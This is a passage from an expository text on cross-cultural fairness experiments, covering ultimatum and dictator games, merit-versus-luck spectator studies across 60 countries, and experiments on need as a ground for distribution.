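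Some evidence from China points the other way. According to *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior*, Zhu and colleagues found that Chinese citizens offered more in both games the longer they had lived under the planned economy. (Older people have generally lived under it for longer, so age may explain part of this.)

Resettlement in Zimbabwe allowed a comparison closer to an experiment. Abigail Barr compared villages founded by settlers in the early 1980s with older villages nearby, where many of the settlers had come from. Mean offers in the ultimatum game were 45 per cent in the new villages and 41 per cent in the old ones. But *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe*, a later analysis of her data, notes that the villages also differed in kinship ties, household size, livestock and the proportion of old people. Any of these could have affected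 how people played.

Within a society, the link between markets and offers largely disappears. In the first project, wage workers made higher offers than their neighbours in only one of the seven groups with data, the Orma. Among the Tsimane, the best predictor of a person's offer was the village they lived in. Neither their own dealings with the market nor the village's distance from the nearest market town predicted offers. Among the Hadza, members of the largest camp offered 40 per cent and those of the smaller camps 27 per cent, although people move freely between camps. A sample from one or two villages may therefore not represent a whole people, just as a sample from one city may not represent a country.

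Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace made this objection after finding that cooperation varied between villages of a single people in India. In a similar study, 720 people in 36 villages played a dictator game and two cooperation games. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* links their choices to how commonly women leave their home community. This is a matter of kinship and residence, which neither project included among its main explanations.

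Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues explain the missing individual effects by arguing that norms belong to groups, so they expect most of the relevant variation to lie between communities. A farmer who never goes to market may still have learned the norms of a village where others do. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because comparisons of people within one village can no longer count against it. The Tsimane results are also hard to reconcile with it, since villages closer to the market were not more generous.

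Some of the differences between groups seem to reflect differences in norms. The Achuar and Quichua share a settlement and intermarry, and Patton paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of rejection. The Achuar still offered far more than the Quichua. In Chile, Mapuche farmers contributed about a third of their money to a common fund, while non-Mapuche townspeople contributed 58 per cent, though the Mapuche had lived among them for at least a century. But Mongols and Kazakhs in western Mongolia made nearly the same offers, despite having very different cultures and histories.

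### What players think they are playing

Researchers use games to isolate people's motives for sharing. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004), in *Overview and Synthesis*, argue that ethnography gives only circumstantial evidence of these motives, since a generous hunter may just be protecting his reputation. An anonymous, one-time game removes such incentives, so players' choices should reflect what they value for its own sake, provided they see the game as the experimenter does.

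The Orma played both the ultimatum game and a public goods game, in which each player can put money into a common fund that the experimenter increases and divides equally among all players. They called the second game the *harambee* game, after the collections that Kenyan communities hold to build a school or a road. The Orma expect richer households to give more to a real harambee, and wealthier players also contributed more in the game, although everyone had received the same sum. Wealth made no difference to their offers in the ultimatum game, which they did not associate with any collection. Wealthier players seem to have been following the rule for a harambee rather than being more generous in general.

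Experimenters can produce such effects deliberately. *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* cites a study of American students who were more than twice as likely to cooperate in a "community game" as in an identical "Wall Street game". In other studies, players changed their offers when they learned their partner's name or when the instructions were worded in terms of taking instead of giving. If a few words can change how students from one country play, players from fifteen societies may well see the same abstract instructions as fifteen different situations. Their offers would still reflect their culture but would not measure one trait on a common scale.

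*Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, which takes the Machiguenga as its main case, rejects the idea that researchers can carry the games from place to place as "social thermometers". It doubts that using a standard procedure makes the results comparable. A thermometer reading means the same thing in Peru and Los Angeles, but an offer of 26 per cent may be an insult in one place and a pleasant surprise in the other.

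Among the Tsimane, Michael Gurven and Jeffrey Winking found only weak links between how generous people were in the games and how much they shared in daily life. This suggests that the games may not measure how fair or generous a person is in general. The parallels that Henrich and colleagues draw are at the level of whole societies, and they can be real even if the people who give most in a game are not the ones who give most at home.

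The research team replies that differences in procedure cannot explain the main pattern. The same experimenter, using the same script, obtained mean offers of 26 per cent from the Machiguenga, 34 from the Mapuche and 48 from students in Los Angeles. Offers also did not depend on how long the experimenter had lived with the group. By 2010 the team was also making more modest claims about what the games measure. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues argue that cash and anonymity lead people to apply their rules for dealing with strangers, as in a market, rather than their rules for kin or neighbours. That would explain why researchers can learn little about sharing at home from how people play. A low offer is therefore not evidence that a society is stingy. The Hadza, for example, make low offers but share meat extensively with one another.

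Rejections and punishment are open to similar doubts. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) had people play the dictator game as well, and found that some punishers divided the money fairly as dictators while others were spiteful. Critics cited in *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* add that, outside the laboratory, people in small-scale societies rarely accept a loss to punish on a third party's behalf. Field research suggests that they act together against an offender, so each of them loses little. In the punishment game, the punisher is a stranger who must act alone.

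One remedy is to put a familiar situation into the game and ask about the norm directly. *A norm about harvest division* describes such a study in the village of Dizhengdang, where households that farm together usually divide the crop by household. The researchers presented the ultimatum game as the division of a shared harvest, and asked the people who decide such divisions what one ought to do and what they thought others would approve of. The study concludes that people follow the norm because they want to keep to tradition, not because others police it. Offers in an abstract game could not have shown which of these motives people had.

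### Equal shares and missing information

Half was the most common offer, alone or tied with a lower one, in eight of the fifteen societies in the first project. People with very different livelihoods thus consider an equal split a suitable way to divide money with someone they cannot identify. The rule isn't universal, since the Machiguenga and Quichua mostly offered far less and recipients almost never refused. The popularity of half also doesn't prove a belief in equality, because half is the easiest division to agree on. In some field experiments outside the two projects, young activists told a whole village to offer half in the ultimatum game, and the researchers discarded the data because nearly everyone obeyed.

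The games provide little evidence about merit or need because the money was again a windfall, a draw decided who proposed, and proposers knew nothing about their partner except that he or she came from the same community. Among students, proposers offer less and responders accept smaller offers when a quiz decides who proposes, which suggests that many players would take merit into account if they had a reason to.

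The players' societies differ in whether a person's contribution to a hunt affects their share of the food. Lamalera's whalers receive parts of the catch according to their role in the hunt. Among the Aché, a hunter who brings in more meat gets no more of it for his family. Offers in both places were close to half or above it, so the bargaining game barely reflected a difference that matters a great deal when people share food.

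One field experiment, reported in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, did vary the recipient's need. In dictator games, the Ik gave about as much as people elsewhere, despite the reputation for extreme selfishness that the anthropologist Colin Turnbull had given them. Neither a needy recipient nor a reminder of supernatural punishment significantly increased giving on its own, but the two together did. The sample was small and not random, so the lack of a clear effect for need alone doesn't show that the Ik disregard it.

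## Merit, luck and the acceptance of inequality

In the 2007 experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, the money came from investments the students had chosen to make rather than from a windfall. The investments grew at different rates by luck.

Suppose person 1 invests q₁ dollars and each becomes a₁ dollars, so that her earnings are a₁q₁. Person 2 invests q₂ at a rate of a₂, and the pair has X = a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ to divide. The three views give person 1 the following fair share, *m*:

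- Egalitarian: m = X / 2
- Meritocrat: m = X · q₁ / (q₁ + q₂)
- Libertarian: m = a₁q₁

The rates work like market prices. If two farmers each grow 50 sacks of different crops and the price of one crop doubles, the libertarian lets the lucky farmer keep the extra money, while the meritocrat divides the proceeds equally because both grew the same amount. Both could claim to follow equity, but they disagree about whether to measure a person's contribution by how much she produced or by what it sold for.

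The students proposed a division for each of their pairs, and each of the two proposals had a 50 per cent chance of taking effect. Nobody could reject a proposal, but everyone had a reason to take more than their fair share. Cappelen and colleagues represented this conflict with the utility

V = y − β(y − m)² / 2X

where *y* is the amount a player takes and β measures how much she minds departing from the fair share. A small excess bothers her little and a large one much more, so she does best by taking y = m + X/β.

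In the earlier example, Anna and Ben each invested 10 dollars. Her money grew more, and she took 45 of the total 60 dollars. In her second pair, she invested 20 dollars to Ben's 10, and each earned 40. For each view, the table shows the β that would explain her first choice and how much she would then take from the 80 dollars in the second pair.

| If Anna is | Fair share, first pair | β that explains taking 45 | Fair share, second pair | Predicted take, second pair |
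|---|---|---|---|---|
| an egalitarian | 30 | 4 | 40 | 60 |
| a meritocrat | 30 | 4 | 53.33 | 73.33 |
| a libertarian | 40 | 12 | 40 | 46.67 |

Her second choice distinguishes the three views. Real choices are noisier than this, so the researchers estimated the mixture of views that best fitted the whole group's choices. They estimated that about 44 per cent of the students were egalitarians, 38 per cent were meritocrats (whom they called liberal egalitarians) and 18 per cent were libertarians. The participants were students at one Norwegian business school, so these percentages are weak evidence about anyone else.

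### Choosing for two strangers

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden used impartial spectators, whose choices involve no self-interest, to compare the United States with Norway, which has much lower income inequality and a more generous welfare state. They reported early results in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2016) and published the final paper in 2020. Their samples were representative of each country's adult population.

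Workers on an online labour platform first completed a task. The researchers put them in pairs in which one worker had earned $6 and the other nothing. A spectator could then leave the money where it was, move some of it or divide it equally. Each spectator decided for one real pair, under one of three treatments:

- Luck: a lottery had decided who got the $6, and moving money cost nothing.
- Merit: the more productive worker had got the $6, and moving money cost nothing.
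- Costly redistribution: a lottery had decided, and for every $2 taken from one worker the other received only $1.

All spectators faced the same starting point and were randomly assigned to a treatment. A difference between the averages for luck and merit therefore shows the effect of the source of the inequality, and a difference between luck and costly redistribution shows the effect of the cost.

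If one worker ends up with *x* and the other with *y*, the inequality the spectator has implemented is |x − y| / (x + y). It is 0 for an equal split, 0.5 for $4.50 and $1.50, and 1 if one worker gets everything. The researchers call this a Gini index, but the usual formula gives half this value for two people, so these numbers are not comparable with a country's Gini index.

Americans implemented average inequality of about 0.36 under luck, which left the worker who started with nothing with about $1.92, and about 0.56 under merit, which left that worker with about $1.32. Norwegians implemented less inequality than Americans in every treatment, but merit raised their average too, by about 0.15. The cost of redistribution had no significant effect in the United States and only a weak one in Norway.

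Norway and the United States had similar shares of meritocrats, fewer than half in each, but Norway had many more egalitarians and the United States many more libertarians. Almås and colleagues point out that people often praise or criticise American institutions as meritocratic even though luck plays a large part in them, and that "libertarian" would describe them better.

### Sixty countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which together contain about 80 per cent of the world's population. Gallup World Poll interviewers asked the question of at least a thousand people in each country in 2018, and of more than 3,600 in China. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version of the paper in September 2026.

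Spectators now had only three options. They could leave the $6 and $0 as they were, change them to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. When redistribution was costly, the last two options became $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 each. The researchers adjusted the sums to local prices and drew the workers from the same online pool for every country.

*The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026) reports that the average implemented Gini in the published article was 0.366 under luck and 0.678 under merit, an increase of 85 per cent. Worldwide, the worker who started with nothing therefore received an average of about $1.90 after losing a lottery and about 97 cents after doing less work. *Merit or luck?* (Mercer, 2026) reports that the cost of redistribution raised implemented inequality by 14 per cent, to about 0.42. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier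 draft of the results, put the effect of merit at 0.26, somewhat below the 0.31 implied by the published averages, and the effect of cost at 0.05, the same as in the published figures. Under either estimate, the effect of merit was at least five times that of cost.

Economists have long treated redistribution as a trade-off between equality and efficiency, so the small effect of cost is surprising. The draft models a spectator who gives *y* dollars to the worker with nothing and dislikes both departing from the fair amount *m* and wasting money:

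V = −β(y − m)² − (cy)²

When moving money is free, *c* is 0 and she gives exactly *m*. When half the money is lost in the transfer, *c* is 1 and she gives mβ / (β + 1). If she thinks $3 is fair, she gives $1.50 with a β of 1 and $2.70 with a β of 9. Spectators reacted little to the cost, which suggests that most have a high β and so care much more about fairness than about waste. But the waste was at most $2 of a research budget. A tax that discouraged people from working would have other costs, and the experiment did not test how people weigh those.

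Countries differed much more over luck than over merit. Acceptance of inequality from luck was lowest in Norway, where a large majority of spectators divided the money equally, and highest in China, where a large majority left the loser of the lottery with nothing. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes a later study of children's rewards in which the same contrast appeared.

Worldwide, an estimated 37 per cent of people are meritocrats, 37 per cent libertarians and 27 per cent egalitarians (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). Canada had the largest share of meritocrats, at 70 per cent, followed by Australia at 68 and Italy at 65. Libertarians were most common in China, at 71 per cent, Vietnam at 64 and Uganda at 63. The share of egalitarians varied less and was slightly higher in poorer countries.

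Norway's position differs between the luck and merit choices. For merit, the draft ranks it only ninth from the bottom in implemented inequality, with Bangladesh, Tanzania, Malawi and five other countries implementing less. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Bertil Tungodden says that "Norway isn't an egalitarian country, it's a meritocratic country". The United States was near the middle for luck but fourth from the top for merit, so Americans stood out in this larger comparison for how much inequality they accepted between a better and a worse performer.

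Almås and colleagues conclude that the meritocratic view is most common in the Western world. There are exceptions, however. In the draft, the source of the inequality mattered more to spectators in Jordan, Turkey and Egypt than to those in the United States. (Each country's sample was spread over three treatments, so small differences in rank mean little, but these countries were far from India and China, where the effect of merit was smallest.)

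Richer countries had a larger share of meritocrats, and the correlation was strong, but people there were no more sensitive to the cost of redistribution than people in poorer countries. Income may not be what matters, because meritocratic countries also tend to be more democratic, equal and individualistic, as Almås says in AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*. Moving from the most collectivist to the most individualist country is associated with an increase of about 40 percentage points in the share of meritocrats, but with only 60 countries and so many related traits, it is hard to tell which trait matters.

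The direction of causation is also unclear. Where pay depends on performance, people may come to approve of this because they want to see their own society as just. Alternatively, countries whose people dislike rewards for luck may build institutions that encourage work and so become richer. Spectators in more unequal countries, and in more unequal regions within countries, also left more inequality in the experiment, and here too either could cause the other.

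### How researchers infer the shares

Each spectator made only one decision, so the researchers could not see how the same person reacted to luck and to merit, and they compared groups instead. Suppose 2,000 people in a country take part, half in each of the two treatments, and any unequal division counts as accepting inequality.

| Treatment | Split equally | Left some inequality |
|---|---|---|
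| Luck (1,000 spectators) | 600 | 400 |
| Merit (1,000 spectators) | 250 | 750 |

Only egalitarians divide equally under merit and only libertarians accept inequality under luck, so egalitarians make up 25 per cent of the population and libertarians 40 per cent. Meritocrats accept inequality under merit but not under luck, so their share is the 75 per cent who accept it under merit minus the 40 per cent who accept it under luck, or 35 per cent. This subtraction assumes that both treatment groups contain the same mixture of views, which is reasonable because people were randomly assigned to them.

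The method cannot classify most individuals. Of the 600 people who split equally under luck, about 250 should be egalitarians and 350 meritocrats, but nobody can tell which are which. Likewise, of the 750 who left some inequality under merit, about 350 should be meritocrats and 400 libertarians, so no choice that a spectator can make identifies her as a meritocrat.

The method also assumes that nobody accepts inequality from luck while rejecting inequality from merit. Some people might see no harm in a lottery prize but think that everyone who works should get the same pay. If 5 per cent of the population held this combination of views, and 35 per cent were libertarians, 40 per cent meritocrats and 20 per cent egalitarians, the table would look the same. Probably few people hold it, but the experiment cannot show how many do.

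The merit treatment also doesn't quite test equity. Spectators learned which worker was more productive, but equity would divide the $6 in proportion to output. If one worker produced 55 units and the other 45, their shares would be $3.30 and $2.70. The closest option in the 60-country study was an equal split, so a spectator who believed in equity and expected a narrow difference would count as an egalitarian. A spectator who left the more productive worker with the whole $6 accepted more inequality than equity would justify, unless the other worker had produced nothing. Productivity also depends on both talent and effort, and people who want to reward effort may regard talent as another kind of luck.

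### Differences within countries

Almås and colleagues report that richer people tend to be more meritocratic than their poorer compatriots. In the 60-country draft, with country held constant, people with high incomes implemented about as much inequality as others, women implemented about 0.01 less than men, and education made no significant difference. The income result need not contradict the finding of Almås and colleagues, because these estimates combine all treatments. A meritocrat accepts little inequality from luck and a lot from merit, so her average can equal that of someone who treats both alike.

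The economist Abigail Barr and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United Kingdom, Spain and South Africa. In their version of the dictator game, each participant divided money among herself and three others, and all four had either earned their starting sums or received them at random. Better-off participants gave more weight to the others' starting sums when those sums had been earned, while poorer participants made no such distinction. Self-interest does not easily explain this difference, because the comparison concerns how participants divided money among the others. Better-off people may expect effort to be rewarded because it has been in their own lives, while poorer people may have learned that it often isn't.

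Education has no consistent relationship with how much inequality people accept. Barr and Miller (2019), in *The effect of education, income inequality and merit on inequality acceptance*, note that in the United States, highly educated participants in the US-Norway experiment accepted significantly more inequality than less educated ones. In Norway they accepted less, but the difference was not significant. Schooling may make people more likely to hold the view their society favours, but results from two countries are weak evidence for that.

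Pamela Jakiela ran dictator games with American students and with villagers in western Kenya, and varied whether the money came from effort or luck. The Americans distinguished between the two more clearly than the villagers. Students differ from villagers in age, income and schooling as well as nationality, so the comparison cannot show that culture is the cause. In a later study, Jakiela, Edward Miguel and Vera te Velde used a scholarship programme that had been open to girls in randomly chosen Kenyan schools and had raised their academic achievement. As young women, those with higher achievement were less willing to take money that someone else had earned. This is better evidence that schooling itself can change how people treat earnings.

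MBA students at an elite American university accepted more inequality than the general population, whether it came from luck or merit. They implemented an average Gini of 0.43 under luck and 0.62 under merit, compared with about 0.36 and 0.56 in the general population. The difference between the two treatments was nearly the same in both groups, so the students were not more meritocratic. They also reacted much more strongly to the cost of redistribution than other Americans, perhaps because of what they study or because business schools attract people who already think this way.

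### Why a spectator might leave the money alone

The 71 per cent of Chinese spectators who left the $6 in place are libertarians only if they did so because they thought the division fair. They may instead have been reluctant to interfere. The 60-country questionnaire listed "leave it as it is" first and redistribution second, and some people may think it is not their place to take money from one stranger and give it to another.

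Such reluctance could distort the shares badly. Suppose that 40 per cent of the people in a country would leave any division alone and that the other 60 per cent are split equally among egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians. The measured shares would then be 60 per cent libertarians and 20 per cent each of the other two types, although only a third of those willing to intervene are libertarians.

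Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) examined this possibility with students at elite universities in China and France, varying how the money was initially divided. Chinese students left the division unchanged more often than French students, whether it was very unequal or fairly equal. The Chinese students who changed it did distinguish between merit and luck. This supports the objection only partly, because sincere libertarians would also accept any initial division, so excluding everyone who left it unchanged removes them along with those reluctant to change it.

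Survey answers from China are also hard to reconcile with the idea that its people are libertarians. NHH's *Inequality acceptance in China* reports a large survey in which Chinese respondents, much like Americans, considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck. Their support for government redistribution was about as high as in Germany and well above the American level. Someone who thinks the state should redistribute but declines to do it herself is hardly a libertarian in the usual sense. However, respondents had nothing at stake and may have given the answers they thought respectable. A cleaner test would place the money in a common pot, tell spectators who had won the lottery, and ask them to assign every dollar, so that leaving one worker with nothing would be as active a choice as dividing equally.

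Spectators may also have understood "luck" in different ways. Tungodden told Science Norway that some cultures do not recognise luck and see a purpose behind every event. A spectator who thinks that God or fate chose the winner may choose not to redistribute the money because she believes it went to the right person. Almås and her colleagues plan to study how their results relate to religion. Religious belief alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, since spectators in Jordan and Egypt, two highly religious countries, were among the least willing to accept inequality from the lottery.

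People who have often seen others get rich through luck may find it more acceptable. According to *Not My Money to Touch* (2023), China's move to a market economy gave more people the chance to become rich, often through luck rather than merit. Others may accept the result of the lottery because it gave both workers the same chance. They might object to a rigged lottery or to inherited wealth, in which case their view would be about fair procedures. The paper defines the libertarian view for cases in which nobody has broken a fair procedure, so the experiment cannot show how many of its libertarians would accept other kinds of luck.

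These doubts bear on whether people who disagree about shares also disagree about principles. If Konow is right that people share general principles, disinterested people who see a case the same way should largely agree. Spectators in all 60 countries received the same description but chose differently, which counts against Konow's view if they understood the description the same way. If "luck" meant chance in Norway and fate in China, some of the disagreement was about what had happened between the two workers rather than about principles.

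### From six dollars to a society

Equal divisions need not come from egalitarians either. Outside experiments, people rarely know why someone earned more, and a meritocrat who is unsure may divide the money almost equally. Cappelen, Möllerström and colleagues (2022), in *A meritocratic origin of egalitarian behavior*, studied how people divide earnings when they don't know whether performance or luck produced the difference. Suppose one worker received $6 and the other nothing, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the first did better work and a 40 per cent chance that the second did. A meritocrat who leaves the money alone is probably right, but if she is wrong, the better worker gets nothing. If she minds large mistakes much more than small ones (in proportion to their square), she will give the first worker $3.60 and the second $2.40. This is close to an equal split, so someone who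 saw only her choice might take her for an egalitarian.

The spectators in the 60-country study had no reason for such doubts if they believed the interviewer. Cappelen and Tungodden argue in a recent article, which Folkestad (2026) discusses in *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?*, that meritocrats can still disagree about taxes because they hold different beliefs about what makes people rich. In the draft results from the 60 countries, these beliefs were uncorrelated with how much inequality people implemented, and both separately helped predict whether people wanted the government to redistribute.

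Six dollars is also a small sum, and people may be more careful when a stranger's living depends on their choice. Paul Hufe and Daniel Weishaar tested this in *Just cheap talk?* (2025) by having people set someone's monthly earnings, between $500 and $5,700. One group knew that their choices might apply to a real person, while another judged hypothetical cases. The two groups answered almost identically, so neither the size of the sum nor the absence of real consequences seems to matter much. Most participants took positions between the strict views, which sorting people into three types tends to hide.

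Even with larger stakes, dividing money between two workers differs from choosing rules for a society. The workers were strangers to the spectators, and in many countries would have been foreigners. Spectators did not have to consider how a rule would affect future effort, who would enforce it, or whether the winners would use their money to gain power over others. Someone who leaves $6 with the winner of a single lottery may still object to an economy in which such lotteries determine where people live and whether their children go to school. Still, spectators who implemented less inequality were also more likely to say that their government should reduce it, which suggests some connection between their choices and their politics.

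The design does not test need as a principle, because spectators learned nothing about how either worker lived. Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians make up the whole population only because the classification has no other group. People who care most about need might reasonably have divided the money equally when they had no information about it. In the 60-country study, spectators could give the worker with nothing at most half the money, or $3, even if they suspected that he was poor and the winner well off.

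## Need as a ground for a larger share

To study need, researchers have to tell people what each claimant lacks.

A person's need is the gap between what she has and what she requires to reach a certain state. According to *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, which compares principles for automated decisions, her claim grows stronger the further she is from that state. The paper lists three kinds of state that usually qualify: survival, a recognisably human life by the standards of one's society, and the ability to fill one's social role (a carpenter needs tools).

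Suppose that in a drought Dina, Eli and Farah each require 100 litres of water a day for their households. Dina has 80 litres, Eli 50 and Farah 20. Dina's need is her shortfall of 20 litres, even if she wants another 200 for her roses and is willing to pay more per litre than Farah. Need also differs from poverty, or lack of money, since Farah may be the richest of the three but have a broken pump.

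Capacity to benefit is how much good each litre does once it arrives. If half of whatever Farah receives leaks out of her tank, a planner who wants the greatest total benefit will send the water to Eli. One who goes by need may send Farah twice as much to make up for the leak. (Doctors face a similar choice between the sickest patients and those whom treatment would help most.)

Now suppose the tank is sound and a lorry brings 60 litres, too little to meet every need. The need rule allows several ways to divide that amount.

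| | Dina | Eli | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litres already held | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Shortfall | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Same proportion of every shortfall | 8 | 20 | 32 |
| Worst-off first | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| Minimum of 50, then equal shares | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The shortfalls add up to 150 litres, so the lorry can cover 40 per cent of each. Under worst-off-first, Farah gets 30 litres to catch up with Eli, and the two of them share the rest. With a guaranteed minimum of 50 litres, Farah gets the same 30 litres first, but then all three share the rest.

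The last division depends heavily on the minimum chosen. If it is 20 litres, everyone already has it, so each household gets 20 and the result is plain equality. If it is 65, the highest level the lorry can supply, the result is the same as worst-off-first. People who all favour a guaranteed minimum could therefore disagree about whether Farah should get 20 litres or 45.

### Grapefruit and avocados

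In the classic experiment on need, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith. Jones gets 100 milligrams of vitamin F from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. Both men value the fruit only for the vitamin, want as much of the vitamin as possible, and cannot trade afterwards.

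Jones has no use for avocados, so Smith can have all 12, which give him 600 milligrams. If Jones gets *g* grapefruit and Smith the rest, they get equal amounts of the vitamin when

100g = 600 + 50(12 − g)

This gives *g* = 8, so each person gets 800 milligrams. Splitting both fruits equally gives each only 600, because Jones's six avocados go to waste.

In another version, the numbers stood for tastes. Jones likes grapefruit and would pay up to a dollar a pound for them, but detests avocados. Smith likes both equally and would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The table shows what 163 people chose in the needs version and what 122 others chose in the tastes version.

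| Jones gets | Smith gets | Vitamin F, Jones / Smith (mg) | Chose it for needs | Chose it for tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 / 600 | 8% | 9% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 / 900 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 / 800 | 82% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 / 750 | 8% | 24% |
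| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 / 600 | 2% | 35% |

When Jones and Smith needed the fruit for its vitamin, a large majority chose the division that gave them equal amounts of the vitamin, and hardly anyone chose the one with the largest total. When the fruit was a matter of taste, the most popular choice was to give Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados.

Answers to the two versions differed more when Yaari and Bar-Hillel lowered Smith's figure from 50 to 20. Equalising the vitamin now required Jones to give up half of his eight grapefruit, and 82 per cent of a new group chose that division. When the figure was the number of cents Smith would pay, only 6 per cent compensated him in this way, while 47 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit. In *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, a later summary of this research, Bar-Hillel (1992) reports that people give a larger share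 to whoever gets less nourishment from the goods, but also to whoever gets more pleasure from them.

Standard theories of fair division do not predict that people treat needs differently from tastes. Maximising total benefit, making the worst-off person as well off as possible, and several models of bargaining all consider only how much each person benefits, so each recommends the same division for needs as for tastes. Yaari and Bar-Hillel point out that needs and tastes are often hard to tell apart. A sculptor who requires expensive materials may have a need, a taste or a claim based on what he produces.

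Even when the division concerned needs, many respondents would compensate Smith only up to a point. When Smith got just 9.1 milligrams of the vitamin from each fruit, the two could get equal amounts only if Jones kept no more than two grapefruit. This division was still the most common answer, but only 38 per cent of the 52 respondents chose it. Another 45 per cent let Jones keep six or more grapefruit and gave Smith all the avocados.

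People didn't always equalise the vitamin when needs were less extreme, either. In one variant, Jones needed vitamin F, which only grapefruit contained, and some vitamin G from avocados to absorb it. Smith needed only vitamin G. The possible combinations of benefit were the same as in the original problem, but only 37 per cent now chose the equal one. Slightly more gave Jones all the grapefruit and split the avocados evenly, although this left him with twice Smith's benefit. They may have seen the avocados, which both men needed, as the only thing to divide.

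The respondents were young applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who answered the question at the end of their entrance exam. They may have treated it as a puzzle and chosen equal amounts of vitamin because that looked like the correct solution. But lecture audiences gave similar answers in a more relaxed setting, as did economists in Israel and the United States, so the exam probably doesn't explain the result. The result is still little evidence about people elsewhere.

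The problem also differs from Farah's because respondents weren't told how much vitamin F either man required or already had. Their answers show that people will compensate someone for benefiting less from a good he needs, but not how much weight people give to the size of a shortfall.

### Need against contribution

Jones and Smith had done nothing to produce the fruit. In working life, the person who needs more has often contributed less, and cultures seem to differ in how they weigh the two. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Social Fairness*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1984 study in which Virginia Murphy-Berman, John Berman and colleagues asked Americans and Indians how a company should divide a bonus among its employees. The Americans favoured contribution and the Indians favoured need. (The chapter calls division by contribution "equity" here, but elsewhere uses the same word for division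 by need.)

Krishnan gave 76 female college students in India a range of cases and found that they favoured both need and merit, depending largely on what was being divided, so it would be too simple to conclude that Indians put need before merit. The students thought it most unfair to ignore merit, though not significantly more unfair than to ignore need. Scarcity had no significant effect, which counts against the idea that need matters more in India because goods are scarcer there.

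Some of the difference between countries may also come from what people mean by "fair". In *Cross-cultural differences in perceptions of distributive justice*, Murphy-Berman and Berman (2002) asked people to judge someone who allocated by merit or by need. Hong Kong respondents considered merit fairer, but thought the person who used it was less nice and more selfish. Indonesians considered need both fairer and kinder. Murphy-Berman, Çukur and Berman found a similar contrast between American students, who separated fairness from warmth, and Turkish students, for whom the two were more closely linked. An American who gives a bonus to the needier employee may see this as generosity rather than justice.

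Asking people to be just can change how much they give to someone in need. *How to Do Empirical Political Philosophy* cites an experiment by Lamm and Schwinger in which participants divided money for textbooks between two people, one of whom had less to spend. Participants told to divide it as justly as possible gave the needier person more than a control group did if he was an acquaintance, but less if he was a friend. The article uses this result to argue that studies of how much people give to the needy cannot show why they give, and that the philosopher David Miller therefore has rather weak evidence that people regard need as a matter of justice.

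### Earnings divided between rich and poor countries

Acting on need is costly when the money is real. Cappelen, Moene and colleagues (2011), in *Needs vs entitlements* (published in 2013), matched students in Norway and Germany with students in Uganda and Tanzania. All 391 participants spent half an hour typing out a text, and a computer randomly assigned each of them a rate of 5 or 10 cents per correct word. Each participant then divided the joint earnings of several pairs they belonged to, knowing the other person's country, output and rate of pay. One of each participant's decisions counted.

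The Europeans earned about $55 on average and the Africans about $19, mainly because the Europeans typed more. When a European was paired with an African, the African had typically earned 27 per cent of the total. The Europeans gave their African partners 32 per cent on average, but gave European partners less than those partners had earned. One European gave four African partners everything and three European partners a little under half.

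Europeans who believed in equality would also give African partners more than they had earned. To separate the two motives, Cappelen and colleagues extended the model from their 2007 experiment, in which players lose utility by departing from the share they think fair. For a European who keeps *y* of a total X when paired with an African, utility is now

V = y − β(y − mₑ)² / 2X − α(y − mₙ)² / 2X

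Here *mₑ* is what she may keep as an egalitarian, meritocrat or libertarian, and *mₙ* is what she may keep if only need counts. The model sets *mₙ* at zero, so that need alone would give the African everything. The weights β and α measure how much she cares about each ideal. If τ = β / (β + α), she does best by keeping

y = τmₑ + (1 − τ)mₙ + X / (β + α)

Suppose a Norwegian libertarian earned $60 of a joint $80, with β = 8 and α = 2. Her two ideals together justify keeping 0.8 × 60 = $48, and self-interest adds $8, so she keeps $56. She gives her partner $24, more than the $20 the partner earned. If she gave need no weight, she would keep $70 and give $10.

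| Estimated weight on need and entitlement | Europeans | Africans |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight on entitlement (τ) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Gave entitlement over 95% of the weight | 55% | 32% |
| Gave need more weight than entitlement | 17% | 34% |

The model predicts that Europeans would have given African partners 22.5 per cent, instead of about 32, if they had had no concern for need. Need therefore affected the division, but most participants gave more weight to contribution.

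Students from each group gave more weight to the principle that favoured them. Cappelen and colleagues call this a self-serving bias, but note that Uganda and Tanzania also have more egalitarian traditions. The model predicts that the difference would remain if the same students divided money between two others. Europeans would give the African 45 per cent, and Africans would give 56 per cent. No one in the experiment divided money between others, so these figures depend on the model.

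The study may also understate how much weight people give to need, because participants had to infer a partner's need from nationality. Students at African universities are rarely among the poorest people in their countries, so a participant who compared the partner with other Ugandans would have had no particular reason to think him needy.

### Needs created in the laboratory

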